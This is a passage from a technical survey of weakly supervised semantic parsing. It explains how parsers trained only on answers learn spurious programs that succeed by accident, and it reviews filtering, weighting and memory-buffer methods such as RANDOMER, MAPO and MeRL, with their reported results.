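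*Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2017) used this design in training. A program received a reward of 1 only if it was right about all four images, which reduces the chance of success by random guessing from 1/2 to 1/16. The parser judged 85.7% of development examples correctly and was right about all four images for 67.4% of sentences. Rewarding programs for each image separately lowered these scores to 58.2% and 11.2%. Always answering "true" scores 55.3% on individual examples, so the parser trained that way had learned very little.

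The stricter reward was not enough by itself, because it was also much sparser. A parser trained on it from scratch scored only 53.2%. Goldman and colleagues first had to teach the parser some programs. They replaced specific words with categories, so that "exactly 3 yellow squares" and "at least 2 blue circles" became the same pattern, and wrote programs for 106 patterns by hand. They then generated about 6,000 training examples from these.

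They also kept a record of how often each abstract program succeeded across all sentences with the same pattern. A program that works by luck for "3 yellow squares" is likely to fail on a sentence about blue circles. Without this record, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.2%.

Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, also compared programs across sentences, which needs no new labels. If two sentences contain "yellow object above a black object", their programs should contain a matching part, and the parser gets extra reward when they do.

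### Filtering by majority vote

In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, Lee, Kim and Jung (2023) tried to use new contexts without asking anyone for the right answers. They assumed that correct programs produce the same results as each other, while spurious ones are wrong in different ways.

For each NLVR sentence, the method takes the programs that give the right answer on the labelled images and runs them on about 80 other images, drawn from training sentences with similar wording. It treats the most common result on each image as correct. A program's score is the share of images on which it gives that result, and the method drops programs that score below 0.8.

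For WikiTableQuestions, the method runs the programs on 40 other tables. A program that uses a Silver column won't run on a table without one, so the method first replaces column names and entries with others of the same type. It also replaces the simple vote with one that gives a program credit for every other program that shares its result.

The gains were small. On NLVR, the share of test sentences for which the parser was right on all four images rose from 74.0% to 75.2% with one parser and from 72.5% to 73.7% with another. On WikiTableQuestions, test accuracy rose from 44.4% to 44.8%, and development accuracy did not change.

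The improvement on NLVR also depended on prior knowledge. Lee and colleagues gave more votes to programs that contained the operations a dictionary associates with the words of the sentence. With equal votes, the score rose only from 74.0% to 74.1%. When they weighted votes by the parser's probabilities, it fell to 72.5%, probably because this gave more votes to spurious programs to which the parser already assigned high probabilities.

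The assumption behind the filter often holds. In Pasupat and Liang's figures, about 3,000 correct programs belong to one group, while some 22,000 spurious programs are spread across more than a thousand other groups, with about 18 in each. The correct group can therefore win a vote without being a majority. Lee and colleagues labelled the programs for 30 NLVR sentences by hand and found that 99.5% of the programs their filter dropped were spurious, but that it caught only 40% of the spurious programs.

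The vote fails when spurious programs outnumber correct ones and agree on an answer. In the hand-made example above, three programs return Thailand after the edit to China's row and only "last win" returns China, so a vote would reject the correct program.

Lee and colleagues found a similar case in their data for the sentence "There are 2 black blocks". A program that checked for exactly two black blocks, which they considered correct, scored 0.62, so the filter dropped it. A program that checked for at least two black blocks scored 1.0, as did one that only checked whether the image contained any object. Every image contains objects, so that last program always returns "true", and its perfect score means the vote was "true" on every image.

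Goldman and colleagues read the same wording the other way. They take "there are 2" to mean "at least 2" and list "exactly 2" as a mistake. A vote among programs can't settle which reading is right, because that depends on what the writer meant.

### What new contexts cost

Like the extra mazes earlier, all these methods use new contexts to expose programs that are right by accident. If a spurious program has an independent probability q of being right in each new context, it is right in all k of them with probability qᵏ. Pasupat and Liang's crowd answers left 7.9% of spurious programs after five tables, which corresponds to a q of about 0.6. Hidden tests for coding agents work the same way.

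Label errors accumulate in the same way. If each label is wrong with probability e, a correct program matches all k labels with probability (1 − e)ᵏ. At an error rate of 4.4%, filtering on five labels discards the correct program for one question in five, which is about what happened with the crowd workers. Adding contexts therefore removes more spurious programs but also more correct ones, unless the labels are very accurate or the filter tolerates some disagreement.

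Getting five new answers for each of the 14,152 training questions in WikiTableQuestions also means collecting 70,760 labels, even with only one worker per table. Suhr and colleagues kept costs down by getting four labels from each writing task. They spent $5,526 on 3,974 writing tasks and 28,723 label checks, or about $1.39 per sentence. The checks were needed, since they changed 8.2% of the labels.

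*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) made labeling programs easier. Its system, APEL, takes candidate database queries from the language model Codex and searches for a small database on which the most likely candidates give different results. A person with no programming experience then picks the right result.

One question asked for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A wrong query looked up the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, and returned the names that appeared on both lists. The mistake is hard to spot in the code, but it is obvious in a database where Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, because the query returns "Alice" though neither Alice has both.

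APEL also allows for human error by lowering the probability of queries that a person's choice contradicts, rather than eliminating them. Suppose one query starts at 60% and a second at 40%, and a person who is right nine times in ten picks the second query's result. The second query's probability rises to 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 86%, and another answer can still reverse this.

In a test on 240 questions, eleven non-programmers using APEL identified the correct query 75% of the time, the same as the database experts who had originally annotated the questions. Codex's first choice was correct 59% of the time. In a separate simulation, the databases that APEL built for each question contained an average of 10 records in total, compared with an average of 33,295 in the original databases. But APEL can only choose among the queries that Codex proposes, and in that simulation none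 of them was correct for 6% of questions.

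## How common objectives favour the wrong successes, 2017 and 2018

Filtering removes spurious programs before a parser learns from them. Without it, correct and spurious programs receive the same reward, and what the parser learns depends on how training divides its updates among them. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) explains why a learner tends to keep favouring the first success it finds, even when that success is accidental.

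### At least 1,600 ways to succeed

They used SCONE, a 2016 dataset in which each example is a series of five instructions that change a small world. In its SCENE domain, people with coloured shirts and hats stand on a stage with ten positions. The ALCHEMY domain has beakers of coloured chemicals, and TANGRAMS has a row of shapes. The parser generates a program from the instructions and receives a reward of 1 if the program turns the starting state into the correct final state.

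In one SCENE instruction, a man in a yellow hat moves to the left of a woman in blue. The correct program is move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue))). But the man also wears a red shirt, and the woman's left is position 1, so move(hasShirt(red), 1) gives the same result. A parser that learns from the second program will associate "yellow hat" with red shirts.

SCENE allows more than 10¹⁵ well-formed programs. Across the three domains, Guu and colleagues found an average of at least 1,600 successful programs per example, almost all of them spurious. In SCENE, each person can be picked out by shirt, hat or position, and each further instruction multiplies the number of combinations.

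### A sum or a product

Two objectives were in common use for this kind of training. Both depend on P(x), the policy's probability of success in context x.

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, which is the sum of P(x) over the training examples. Maximum marginal likelihood maximises the sum of log P(x), which is equivalent to maximising the product of the P(x).

Suppose one policy succeeds on two examples with probabilities 0.90 and 0.01, and another succeeds on them with probabilities 0.50 and 0.40. Expected reward adds the probabilities, giving 0.91 and 0.90, so it slightly favours the first policy. Marginal likelihood multiplies them, giving 0.009 and 0.20, so it strongly favours the second. A product of probabilities is small whenever any one of them is small, so under marginal likelihood a learner can't make up for failing on one example by doing well on another.

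The same difference appears in the updates. The gradient of P(x) is Σₐ π(a | x) R(a | x, y) ∇log π(a | x), as in REINFORCE. Since ∇log P = ∇P / P, the gradient for marginal likelihood is the same sum divided by P(x). Each successful program a therefore pulls the parameters towards itself with a weight q(a):

- q(a) = π(a | x) for expected reward,
- q(a) = π(a | x) / P(x) for marginal likelihood.

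The weights for one example add up to P(x), the parser's probability of success on that example, under expected reward, and to 1 under marginal likelihood. An example on which the parser succeeds once in a thousand attempts therefore has a total weight of 0.001 under expected reward but the same weight as every other example under marginal likelihood.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2026) revisits this comparison for language models. Its method approximates marginal likelihood by changing one divisor. If 2 of 100 rollouts succeed, plain REINFORCE divides by the number of rollouts and gives each success a weight of 1/100, while this method divides by the number of successes and gives each a weight of 1/2. With a small model trained on a million generated mazes, the method did better using four rollouts per maze than a standard expected-reward method did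 using 128.

Neither objective distinguishes a correct success from a spurious one, though. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that if the model is flexible enough, both objectives reach their maximum whenever the policy puts all its probability on answers marked correct, no matter how it divides the probability among them.

### Why early finds crowd out the rest

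A parser can't run every program, so it has to search. REINFORCE samples programs from the current policy. Methods that maximise marginal likelihood usually use beam search, which keeps the B most probable partial programs after each symbol. In both cases, the parser is most likely to find and reinforce programs that already have high probability under the current policy. If the correct program starts with a low probability, the search misses it, so its probability stays low and later searches miss it too.

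Short programs have an advantage from the start, even if the parser chooses evenly among symbols at each step. The parser writes the correct program above as six symbols (yellow, hasHat, blue, hasShirt, leftOf, move) and the spurious one as four (red, hasShirt, 1, move). If there were ten symbols to choose from at each step, the spurious program would have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the correct one 1 in a million.

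Guu and colleagues' randomised beam search fills the B places in the beam one at a time. For each place, it picks any remaining continuation at random with probability ε, and otherwise picks the most probable one left. With B = 32 and ε = 0.15, it fills about five of the 32 places at random at each step.

Sampling from the policy with occasional random actions also adds variety, but it can return the same program many times. If one program has a probability of 0.9, about 29 of 32 samples from the policy will be copies of it. A beam never holds the same program twice, so a beam of 32 has 31 places left for other programs.

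In tests on all five instructions, randomisation with ε = 0.15 raised accuracy from 23.2% to 48.3% in ALCHEMY, from 0.0% to 34.3% in TANGRAMS and from 20.1% to 33.5% in SCENE. With a larger beam of 128 places and no randomness, accuracy in SCENE fell to 13.9%.

### Equal rewards, unequal updates

Even if the search finds every successful program, the objectives can still favour a spurious one, because they weight successful programs in proportion to the policy's current probabilities. Suppose an example has two successful programs, a spurious one with probability 0.10 and the correct one with probability 0.001. Marginal likelihood gives the spurious program 0.10 / 0.101, or about 99% of the weight, and the correct one about 1%. Expected reward gives both programs smaller weights, but in the same 100 to 1 ratio.

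Guu and colleagues wanted successful programs to receive more equal updates, so they raised the marginal-likelihood weights to a power β between 0 and 1 and rescaled them to add up to 1:

q_β(a) = q(a)^β / Σₐ′ q(a′)^β.

This is called the β-meritocratic update. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary marginal likelihood, and β = 0 gives every successful program the same weight. If one of two successful programs is 100 times as probable as the other, β = 0.5 reduces the ratio to 10 to 1, giving them weights of about 91% and 9%.

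The table below shows the consequences for a softmax policy with one adjustable number per program. The remaining 89.9% of the probability is spread thinly over a very large number of failing programs, and the learner makes one update with a step size of 1.

| Update | Weight on spurious program | Weight on correct program | Spurious program: 10% becomes | Correct program: 0.100% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
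| Expected reward | 0.100 | 0.001 | 10.8% | 0.099% |
| Marginal likelihood (β = 1) | 0.990 | 0.010 | 21.3% | 0.088% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 20.0% | 0.097% |
| β = 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 14.2% | 0.157% |

All four updates make the learner more likely to earn the reward, but only β = 0 makes the correct program more likely. The other three give the correct program a positive weight, but they raise the spurious program's probability so much that the correct program's probability falls. It falls most under marginal likelihood in this single step because that update is larger overall.

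Repeating the update on the same example makes this worse. In *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023) prove that training a simple softmax model on one example with marginal likelihood eventually puts all the probability on the acceptable answer that was most probable at the start, or splits it among those tied for most probable. They designed an alternative objective that keeps the ratios between acceptable answers fixed.

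A similar bias occurs even when a model cannot succeed by accident. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a language model to write mathematical proofs for a proof checker that accepts only valid ones. Training often raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones. They therefore reduced the reward for the more probable correct proofs by up to a quarter. They attribute the bias to the way the optimiser works, since their objective does not itself favour likely proofs.

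However, equal weights don't favour correct programs. If 10 of 1,600 successful programs are correct and the search finds all 1,600, β = 0 gives the correct ones a combined 0.6% of the weight. The update no longer favours programs that are already probable, but incorrect programs still get most of the weight because there are more of them.

### Results on SCONE

Guu and colleagues combined randomised beam search with the β-meritocratic update and called the result RANDOMER. The table shows the percentage of test examples in which the model reached the correct final state after five instructions.

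| Method | ALCHEMY | TANGRAMS | SCENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system (2016) | 52.3 | 27.6 | 14.7 |
| REINFORCE | 44.6 | 37.3 | 33.9 |
| Marginal likelihood with beam search | 47.3 | 32.2 | 32.5 |
| RANDOMER | 52.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 |

The gain is large only in SCENE, which has the most complex programs. In TANGRAMS, where a program can refer to an object only by its index, REINFORCE did equally well.

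The meritocratic update also accounts for less of the improvement than these figures suggest. Guu and colleagues chose β separately for each domain, and the best settings for ALCHEMY and TANGRAMS had β = 1, which is ordinary marginal likelihood. In SCENE, RANDOMER used β = 0, but it also represented the unfinished program by the objects already selected instead of by its last few symbols. Randomised beam search without either change reached 33.5% accuracy. Setting β = 0 alone raised this to 42.4%, and the new representation alone raised it to 43.1%.

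A comparison with the same search and representation shows how much the weights matter:

| Weights | ALCHEMY | TANGRAMS | SCENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Marginal likelihood (β = 1) | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| β = 0.25 | 48.9 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| β = 0 | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

No single value of β was best. Guu and colleagues suggest starting with a low β while the policy is unreliable and raising it towards 1 as the policy improves. In ALCHEMY, training with β = 0 reached 60% validation accuracy in half as many steps as training with β = 1, though the final accuracies were similar.

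The expected-reward weights failed almost completely here, but REINFORCE, which maximises the same objective, reached 33.9% in SCENE. Guu and colleagues report that REINFORCE also made no progress until they added random actions. They note that these actions distort its estimate of the gradient and make the weights more even, so its result is not a pure test of expected reward.

In one training example, the instruction has a man in a purple shirt and red hat move just to the right of a man in a red shirt and yellow hat. The parser trained with marginal likelihood and ordinary beam search gave a probability of 0.887 to a program that moves the second person to position 2. That program produces the right final state but ignores the shirts and hats. The parser trained with RANDOMER gave no program more than 0.122 and divided its probability among several successful programs, some of them correct.

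The first parser earned more reward on this example than RANDOMER, so it would have looked better on a training curve. On test examples, it referred to people only by their position, while RANDOMER also referred to them by their shirts and hats.

### When accidents cancel out

The analysis so far considers updates from one example at a time. Guu and colleagues remark in a footnote that averaging over many examples helps to separate correct programs from spurious ones. If several instructions mention a yellow hat, the program hasHat(yellow) succeeds in all of them, so its updates add up. The spurious programs follow no consistent pattern across the examples, so their updates may cancel.

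How well this works depends on the weights. Suppose the correct reading of "yellow hat" succeeds in every example, but each example also has a successful spurious reading that is 100 times as probable. Marginal likelihood gives the correct reading about 1% of the weight in each example, so a spurious reading that recurs in more than about 1% of the examples receives more weight in total. With equal weights, the correct reading receives more total weight than any spurious reading that fails in some examples. The meritocratic update is thus most useful when spurious programs vary from example to example.

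Cancellation fails completely when the same accident happens every time. *On the Power of Deep but Naive Partial Label Learning* (2020) describes a formal version of this limit, due to Liu and Dietterich. If a particular wrong label appears alongside the right one in every training example, a learner can't tell them apart, however much data it has. The Gold and Rank programs have this problem on medal tables sorted by gold.

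A family of spurious programs can also survive even if no single program in it does. Everyone on the SCENE stage has a position, so a parser can always find some successful program that refers to people by position number. That may be why the baseline learned to do this despite training on thousands of examples.

Sometimes a spurious habit wins even though it fails on half of the examples. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, construct a case with two equally common prompts, "1" and "2". The model adds two symbols, each of them 1 or 2. The verifier accepts "1, 1" after either prompt, but it also accepts "2, 2" after the prompt "1". If the model writes 1 with probability p at each step, its expected reward is

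p² + ½(1 − p)².

This expression falls as p rises from 0 to 1/3, then increases. A model that starts with p below 1/3 therefore learns to write "2, 2" every time. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training gets stuck there, at a success rate of 50%, although "1, 1" would always succeed. A correct first step helps only if a correct second step is likely to follow, which it isn't early in training.

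Marginal likelihood would avoid this trap if its gradient were exact, because the product of the two success probabilities, p² × [p² + (1 − p)²], increases with p from 0 to 1. The gradient divides by each prompt's success probability, so the prompt "2" gains influence as success on it becomes rarer. But the learner still has to find such a success, and at p = 0.05 it would do so only once in 400 attempts on average.

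Marginal likelihood can also favour the wrong outputs. Zombori and colleagues trained a model on two examples with the same input, one that accepts A or B and another that accepts A or C, so only A satisfies both. They deliberately started the model with a strong preference for B and C. With ten possible outputs, training with marginal likelihood failed to find A in six of 30 runs, and with 100 outputs it failed in all ten runs. Training with their ratio-preserving objective found A reliably.

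*FAPO* (2025) reports that, before reinforcement learning, 20–40% of language models' correct answers came from flawed reasoning, and that this share fell during training but did not disappear.

### The case for a better search

Misra, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations*, agreed that REINFORCE performs badly on such tasks but disagreed about the remedy. They objected to randomised search because random noise need not lead towards the correct program. They used a dataset of 17,553 questions about tables, arranged in short sequences.

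They kept the expected-reward objective but used off-policy sampling, drawing programs from a separate exploration policy, u. To correct for this, they multiplied each update by π(a | x) / u(a | x, y). If the parser would write a successful program once in 1,000 attempts and u selects it half the time, the program turns up 500 times as often and each update is 1/500 of the size. The average update stays the same, but the parser learns from frequent small updates instead of rare large ones.

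The exploration policy also used the right answer, ranking unfinished programs by how much their current result overlapped with it and breaking ties with the parser's scores. This gave the search a much denser signal than a reward of 0 or 1 for the finished program.

Misra and colleagues then added *policy shaping*, which uses prior knowledge to steer the search away from spurious programs. It multiplies the exploration policy's probability for each program by a factor proportional to exp(η × critique), and rescales the results to add up to 1. The critique score has two parts:

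- the share of the program's table words, such as column names, that also occur in the question,
- one point for each matching pair from a list of 40, such as "most" in the question and Max in the program.

One of their examples is the question "what nation scored the most points". The correct program, "Select Nation Where Points is Max", scores 1 for its table words and 1 for the pair, a total of 2. The best player is in the first row, so "Select Nation Where Index is Min" returns the same answer. This spurious program scores 0.5, because the question mentions nations but not the index. With η = 5, the value Misra and colleagues used, shaping multiplies the odds of the correct program against the spurious one by e^7.5, or about 1,800.

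The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Update | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Marginal likelihood | 31.0 | 32.3 |
| Meritocratic, β = 0 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Meritocratic, β = ∞ | 41.6 | 45.2 |
| Off-policy policy gradient | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Margin method | 43.7 | 49.7 |

Off-policy sampling raised the accuracy of policy gradients from 2.4% to 42.6%, well above that of marginal likelihood. Policy gradients maximise expected reward with or without off-policy sampling, so the difference came from the programs that the parser learned from. Guu and colleagues' result therefore does not show that expected reward is a poor objective in general.

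The best meritocratic setting, β = ∞, was also the opposite of the one that worked in SCENE. It gives all the weight to the successful program that the parser already scores highest. The margin method in the last row uses the same program and raises its score relative to wrong programs that score above it or too close to it.

Misra and colleagues attribute the disagreement over β to the quality of the search. In their view, a parser should commit to one program if the search usually finds the right one, and spread its updates over several if the search is unreliable. Their results fit this explanation, since shaping raised accuracy by 3.6 points with β = ∞ and by 6.0 with the margin method, but lowered it by 1.2 with β = 0. But the two teams used different parsers and datasets, so the search may not be the only reason.

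Misra and colleagues checked whether shaping reduced accidental success by examining the top program for 100 training questions after training with the margin method. The number of spurious programs fell from 53 without shaping to 23 with it. For a question about which teams had more than 21 losses, the search without shaping settled on a program that looked up the losses in row 15, while the search with shaping found "Losses > 21".

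The word list helped only as a guide during training. When Misra and colleagues made the critique a permanent part of the parser, accuracy on development questions fell from 44.1% to 37.1%. They suggest that such a strong preference for matching words made it harder for the parser to generalise.

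## Stored successes and learned auxiliary rewards, 2018 and 2019

REINFORCE uses each rollout for one update and then discards it. A parser that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts may sample a correct program, become slightly more likely to produce it, and not sample it again for another 1,000 attempts. By then, other updates may have made the program even less likely.

*Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing* (Liang, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) introduced MAPO, which stores the successful programs a parser finds for each question in a buffer and reuses them in later updates. This helps with sparse rewards, but some of the stored programs reach the right answer by accident. Agarwal and colleagues (2019), whose paper defined the problem of sparse and underspecified rewards, built on MAPO and tried to learn which stored successes to trust.

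### Splitting the expected reward

Earlier methods also stored successful programs, but they often trained the parser to raise the probability of every stored program equally. Liang and colleagues object that this no longer maximises expected reward, and that it strengthens spurious programs along with correct ones.

MAPO keeps expected reward as its objective and changes only how the parser estimates it. Let B be the buffer for one question, and let π_B be the total probability that the policy gives to the programs in B. The expected reward is then

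J = π_B × E_in[R] + (1 − π_B) × E_out[R].

E_in is an average over the programs in the buffer, weighted by their current probabilities, and E_out is the same kind of average over all other programs. The gradient splits in the same way:

∇J = π_B × E_in[R ∇log π(a | x)] + (1 − π_B) × E_out[R ∇log π(a | x)].

The split only regroups the terms of the original sum, so it adds no bias. If the buffer is small, the parser can go through every program in it and compute the first part exactly. It estimates the second part by sampling programs from the policy and rejecting any already in the buffer.

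Suppose a question has a single successful program, which the policy samples with probability 0.001, and let g be the gradient of that program's log probability. The true gradient of the expected reward is then 0.001g. A single REINFORCE rollout without a baseline estimates this gradient as g about once in 1,000 attempts and as 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average, but its standard deviation is about 0.032g, 32 times the true gradient. Once the program is in the buffer, MAPO computes 0.001g exactly, because no program outside the buffer earns a reward. Real buffers miss some successful programs, so some variance remains, but it comes only from sampling outside the buffer.

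When a large buffer makes exact computation too slow, the parser samples from the buffer as well. This still reduces the variance because the two parts keep their correct weights.

Liang and colleagues also left out the baseline that REINFORCE normally subtracts from the reward. According to their analysis, a baseline lowers the variance only when π_B, the total probability the policy gives to the buffer's contents, is high enough. If gradients vary equally inside and outside the buffer, the threshold in their formula is about 0.29, which a parser is unlikely to reach early in training.

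### Clipping the weight of the buffer

An exact gradient can still be too small to be useful. In the example above, the parser knows precisely that it should move by 0.001g, and at that rate it will hardly improve. MAPO therefore sets a minimum weight c for any buffer that contains a success, and replaces π_B with

max(π_B, c).

With c = 0.1, the value Agarwal and colleagues used in their maze, a buffer with a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 0.1, so the stored success contributes 100 times as much to the gradient. The weight of everything outside the buffer falls from 0.999 to 0.9.

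Clipping introduces bias because the parser no longer follows the gradient of expected reward. The bias lasts only until the policy gives the buffer a probability of at least c. Liang and colleagues tracked the share of questions with clipped buffers and found that it approached zero near the end of training.

Clipping places MAPO between expected reward and marginal likelihood. With c = 0.1, the stored successes for a question have a total weight of at least 0.1, compared with 1 under marginal likelihood. But clipping does not change their relative weights, so a spurious program that is more probable than a correct one still gets more weight.

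### Never trying the same program twice

A buffer is useful only if the parser finds something to put in it. To avoid sampling the same likely programs repeatedly, MAPO uses what Liang and colleagues call systematic exploration:

1. The parser keeps a record of every program it has finished, and of every partial program whose continuations it has exhausted.
2. As it writes a new program, it considers only those next symbols that lead to something not yet on record, and samples among them according to the policy.
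3. When it completes a program, it runs it, adds the program to the record, and stores it in the buffer if it earned a reward.
4. If a partial program has no untried continuations left, the parser adds that partial program to the record as well.

A Bloom filter, a compact data structure, can hold billions of these entries in a few gigabytes. Before training, a random policy explored 50,000 programs for each question in WikiTableQuestions. Trigger words, like those Pasupat and Liang had tried, limited the operations this first search could use.

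MAPO assumes that the agent chooses from a finite number of discrete actions, and that the same actions always lead to the same result and reward. Without the second assumption, a stored success might fail the next time, and a failed trajectory might be worth repeating. Both assumptions hold for a program run on a fixed table, but neither does for a robot moving among people.

### What the buffer added

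Liang and colleagues tested MAPO on WikiTableQuestions and on WikiSQL, a larger dataset with 80,654 questions about 24,241 Wikipedia tables. WikiSQL questions are simpler because they need only a column, some conditions and perhaps an operation such as counting or averaging. The dataset includes a correct database query for every question, but MAPO learned from the answers alone.

The table shows average percent accuracy on development questions over five runs. Iterative maximum likelihood raises the probability of all stored successes equally.

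| Method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | under 10 | under 10 |
| Iterative maximum likelihood | 36.8 | 70.1 |
| Marginal likelihood | 39.7 | 70.7 |
| MAPO | 42.3 | 72.2 |
| MAPO without systematic exploration | under 10 | under 10 |
| MAPO without weight clipping | under 10 | under 10 |

MAPO needed both additions because the buffer has to contain successful programs, and training has to give them weight while the parser still assigns them low probability. With both, expected reward beat marginal likelihood, which fits Misra and colleagues' finding that expected reward works well once the parser has enough successes to learn from. Iterative maximum likelihood did worst of the three methods that learned from stored programs, particularly on WikiTableQuestions, where Liang and colleagues consider it vulnerable to spurious programs.

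Single MAPO models averaged 43.1% on the WikiTableQuestions test set, slightly below the best earlier result of 43.7%. The 46.3% in the paper's abstract comes from an ensemble that combines the predictions of ten models. On the WikiSQL test set, single models averaged 72.1% and an ensemble of ten reached 74.9%. The best parser trained on the annotated queries scored 78.5%.

### Covering every success or settling on a few

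Agarwal and colleagues noticed that one earlier paper had found iterative maximum likelihood better than maximizing expected reward for learning to write programs, while another had found it much worse. They traced the disagreement to what each objective does when a question has several successful programs.

For one question, iterative maximum likelihood maximises the average log probability of the successes found so far:

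O = (1 / |B|) Σ log π(a | x), summing over every a in B.

Suppose a question has two successful programs. One policy gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and another gives each 0.5.

| Objective | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 |
| Log marginal likelihood | 0 | 0 |
| Iterative maximum likelihood | −2.31 | −0.69 |

Expected reward and marginal likelihood depend only on the total, so they are the same for both policies. The iterative maximum likelihood objective is much higher for the even split, because the logarithm of 0.01 is a large negative number.

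The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, gives a more general account of the difference:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)].

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions being compared. Let π* be an ideal policy that divides its probability equally among all successful programs, and let π be the learned policy. Iterative maximum likelihood minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which averages over π*. This divergence grows without limit as π's probability for any successful program approaches zero, so π has to give some probability to every one. This direction is called mode-covering.

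Maximising expected reward with a small bonus for randomness corresponds to minimising the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the learner's own policy. This mode-seeking divergence heavily penalises placing probability on failures, but only lightly penalises ignoring most of the successes. For the uneven policy above, the mode-covering divergence is 1.61 and the mode-seeking one is 0.64. If the second program's probability fell to zero, the mode-covering divergence would become infinite, while the mode-seeking one would rise only to 0.69.

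Agarwal and colleagues argue that mode covering is better for exploration and mode seeking is better for the final policy. A learner that gives weight to all the successful programs it has found keeps sampling near each of them, so it finds more. On both datasets, iterative maximum likelihood left a few percent fewer questions without any successful program than MAPO did, and it also collected more successful programs. But a policy that treats all those programs as equally good also learns from the ones that reach the right answer by accident.

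This also explains why the earlier papers disagreed. In the one that favoured iterative maximum likelihood, each program had to work on several inputs, so few programs succeeded by luck and the main difficulty was finding any that worked.

The paper's method, MAPOX, first trains a parser with iterative maximum likelihood to collect programs, then adds them to the buffers of a new MAPO parser. The new parser starts with more correct programs, but also more spurious ones.

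### Learning which successes to reward

To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the reward of 1 with a graded auxiliary reward:

R_φ(a | x, y) = φ · f(a, x) × R(a | x, y).

Here f(a, x) is a list of features that describe the trajectory and its relation to the instruction, and φ gives each feature a weight. Because of the factor R, a failure still gets zero reward, so the auxiliary reward only ranks the successes.

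For questions about tables, they used eleven features. Six describe how the program uses the names, numbers and dates in the question, three describe how it uses columns that match the question's wording, and two depend on the program's length. For the question about silver medals, the correct program uses two columns that the question mentions, Nation and Silver, while the Gold and Rank programs each use only one of the mentioned columns.

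The method has no labels for correct and spurious programs from which to set the weights φ. Agarwal and colleagues instead proposed choosing φ so that the trained policy has high accuracy on a separate validation set, because a policy that learns from spurious successes should do worse on questions it hasn't trained on.

Their main method, Meta Reward Learning (MeRL), adjusts the weights and the policy together. Each round has five steps:

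1. Draw a batch of training questions and a batch of validation questions.
2. Sample programs for both from the current policy, and add the successful ones to a training buffer and a validation buffer.
3. Take a trial step that makes the policy earn more auxiliary reward on the training questions: θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ O_train(θ, φ).
4. Measure how likely the new policy θ′ is to produce the successes in the validation buffer, using the original reward of 0 or 1, and move φ in the direction that would have made this higher: φ′ = φ + γ ∇_φ O_val(θ′).
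5. Keep both θ′ and φ′.

The fourth step works because θ′ depends on φ. If we leave out a bonus for randomness, the trial step is α Σ φ · f(a, x) ∇π(a | x), summed over the stored training successes. Differentiating the validation objective with respect to the weight of feature j gives

∂O_val / ∂φⱼ = α Σ fⱼ(a, x) [∇O_val(θ′) · ∇π(a | x)].

The bracket is positive if making the training program a more likely also makes the validation successes more likely. A feature gains weight if the programs that have it tend to help on validation questions, and loses weight if they tend to hurt.

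For example, suppose the bracket is 0.02 for the Silver program and −0.01 for the Gold program. A feature that is 1 only for the Silver program adds 0.02 to the sum, so its weight rises, while a feature that is 1 only for the Gold program adds −0.01, so its weight falls. The next trial step will favour the Silver program more, even though the learner was never given the correct program.

The second method, Bayesian Optimization Reward-Learning (BoRL), treats training as a black box. It picks a set of weights, keeps only the stored programs that these weights rank highest, trains a policy on them and measures the policy's validation accuracy. It then uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose which weights to try next.

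BoRL can optimise accuracy directly, while MeRL needs a differentiable objective. BoRL also searches the whole range of weights instead of improving them step by step. But it must train a policy for every trial, and Agarwal and colleagues ran 512 trials for WikiTableQuestions and 384 for WikiSQL. BoRL's weights also stay fixed during each training run, whereas MeRL can change them as the policy improves.

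### The cost of accidents in a maze

The maze experiment isolates and measures the damage caused by spurious successes. Each maze is a 7 × 7 grid with 14 traps and a goal in one corner. The instruction gives the safe route in reverse order, so the agent has to learn to read it backwards. Agarwal and colleagues used 240 mazes for training, 60 for validation and 300 for testing.

They removed the exploration problem by starting the buffer with the correct trajectory for every training maze. One agent learned from these alone, while the others also had spurious trajectories added. The features for the learned rewards compare how often words occur in the instruction with how often actions occur in the trajectory, both singly and in pairs. The correspondence between words and actions must be learned.

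All the agents solved almost 100% of the training mazes. The table shows the percentage of new mazes they solved, averaged over five runs.

| Training signal | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and spurious trajectories, equal reward | 73.0 | 69.8 |
| The same, with BoRL | 75.3 | 72.3 |
| The same, with MeRL | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| Correct trajectories only | 95.7 | 92.6 |

Spurious trajectories lowered the agent's score on the test mazes by 22.8 points, even though the agent always had the correct trajectory available too. Better exploration could not have reduced this loss, which was not visible in the training score.

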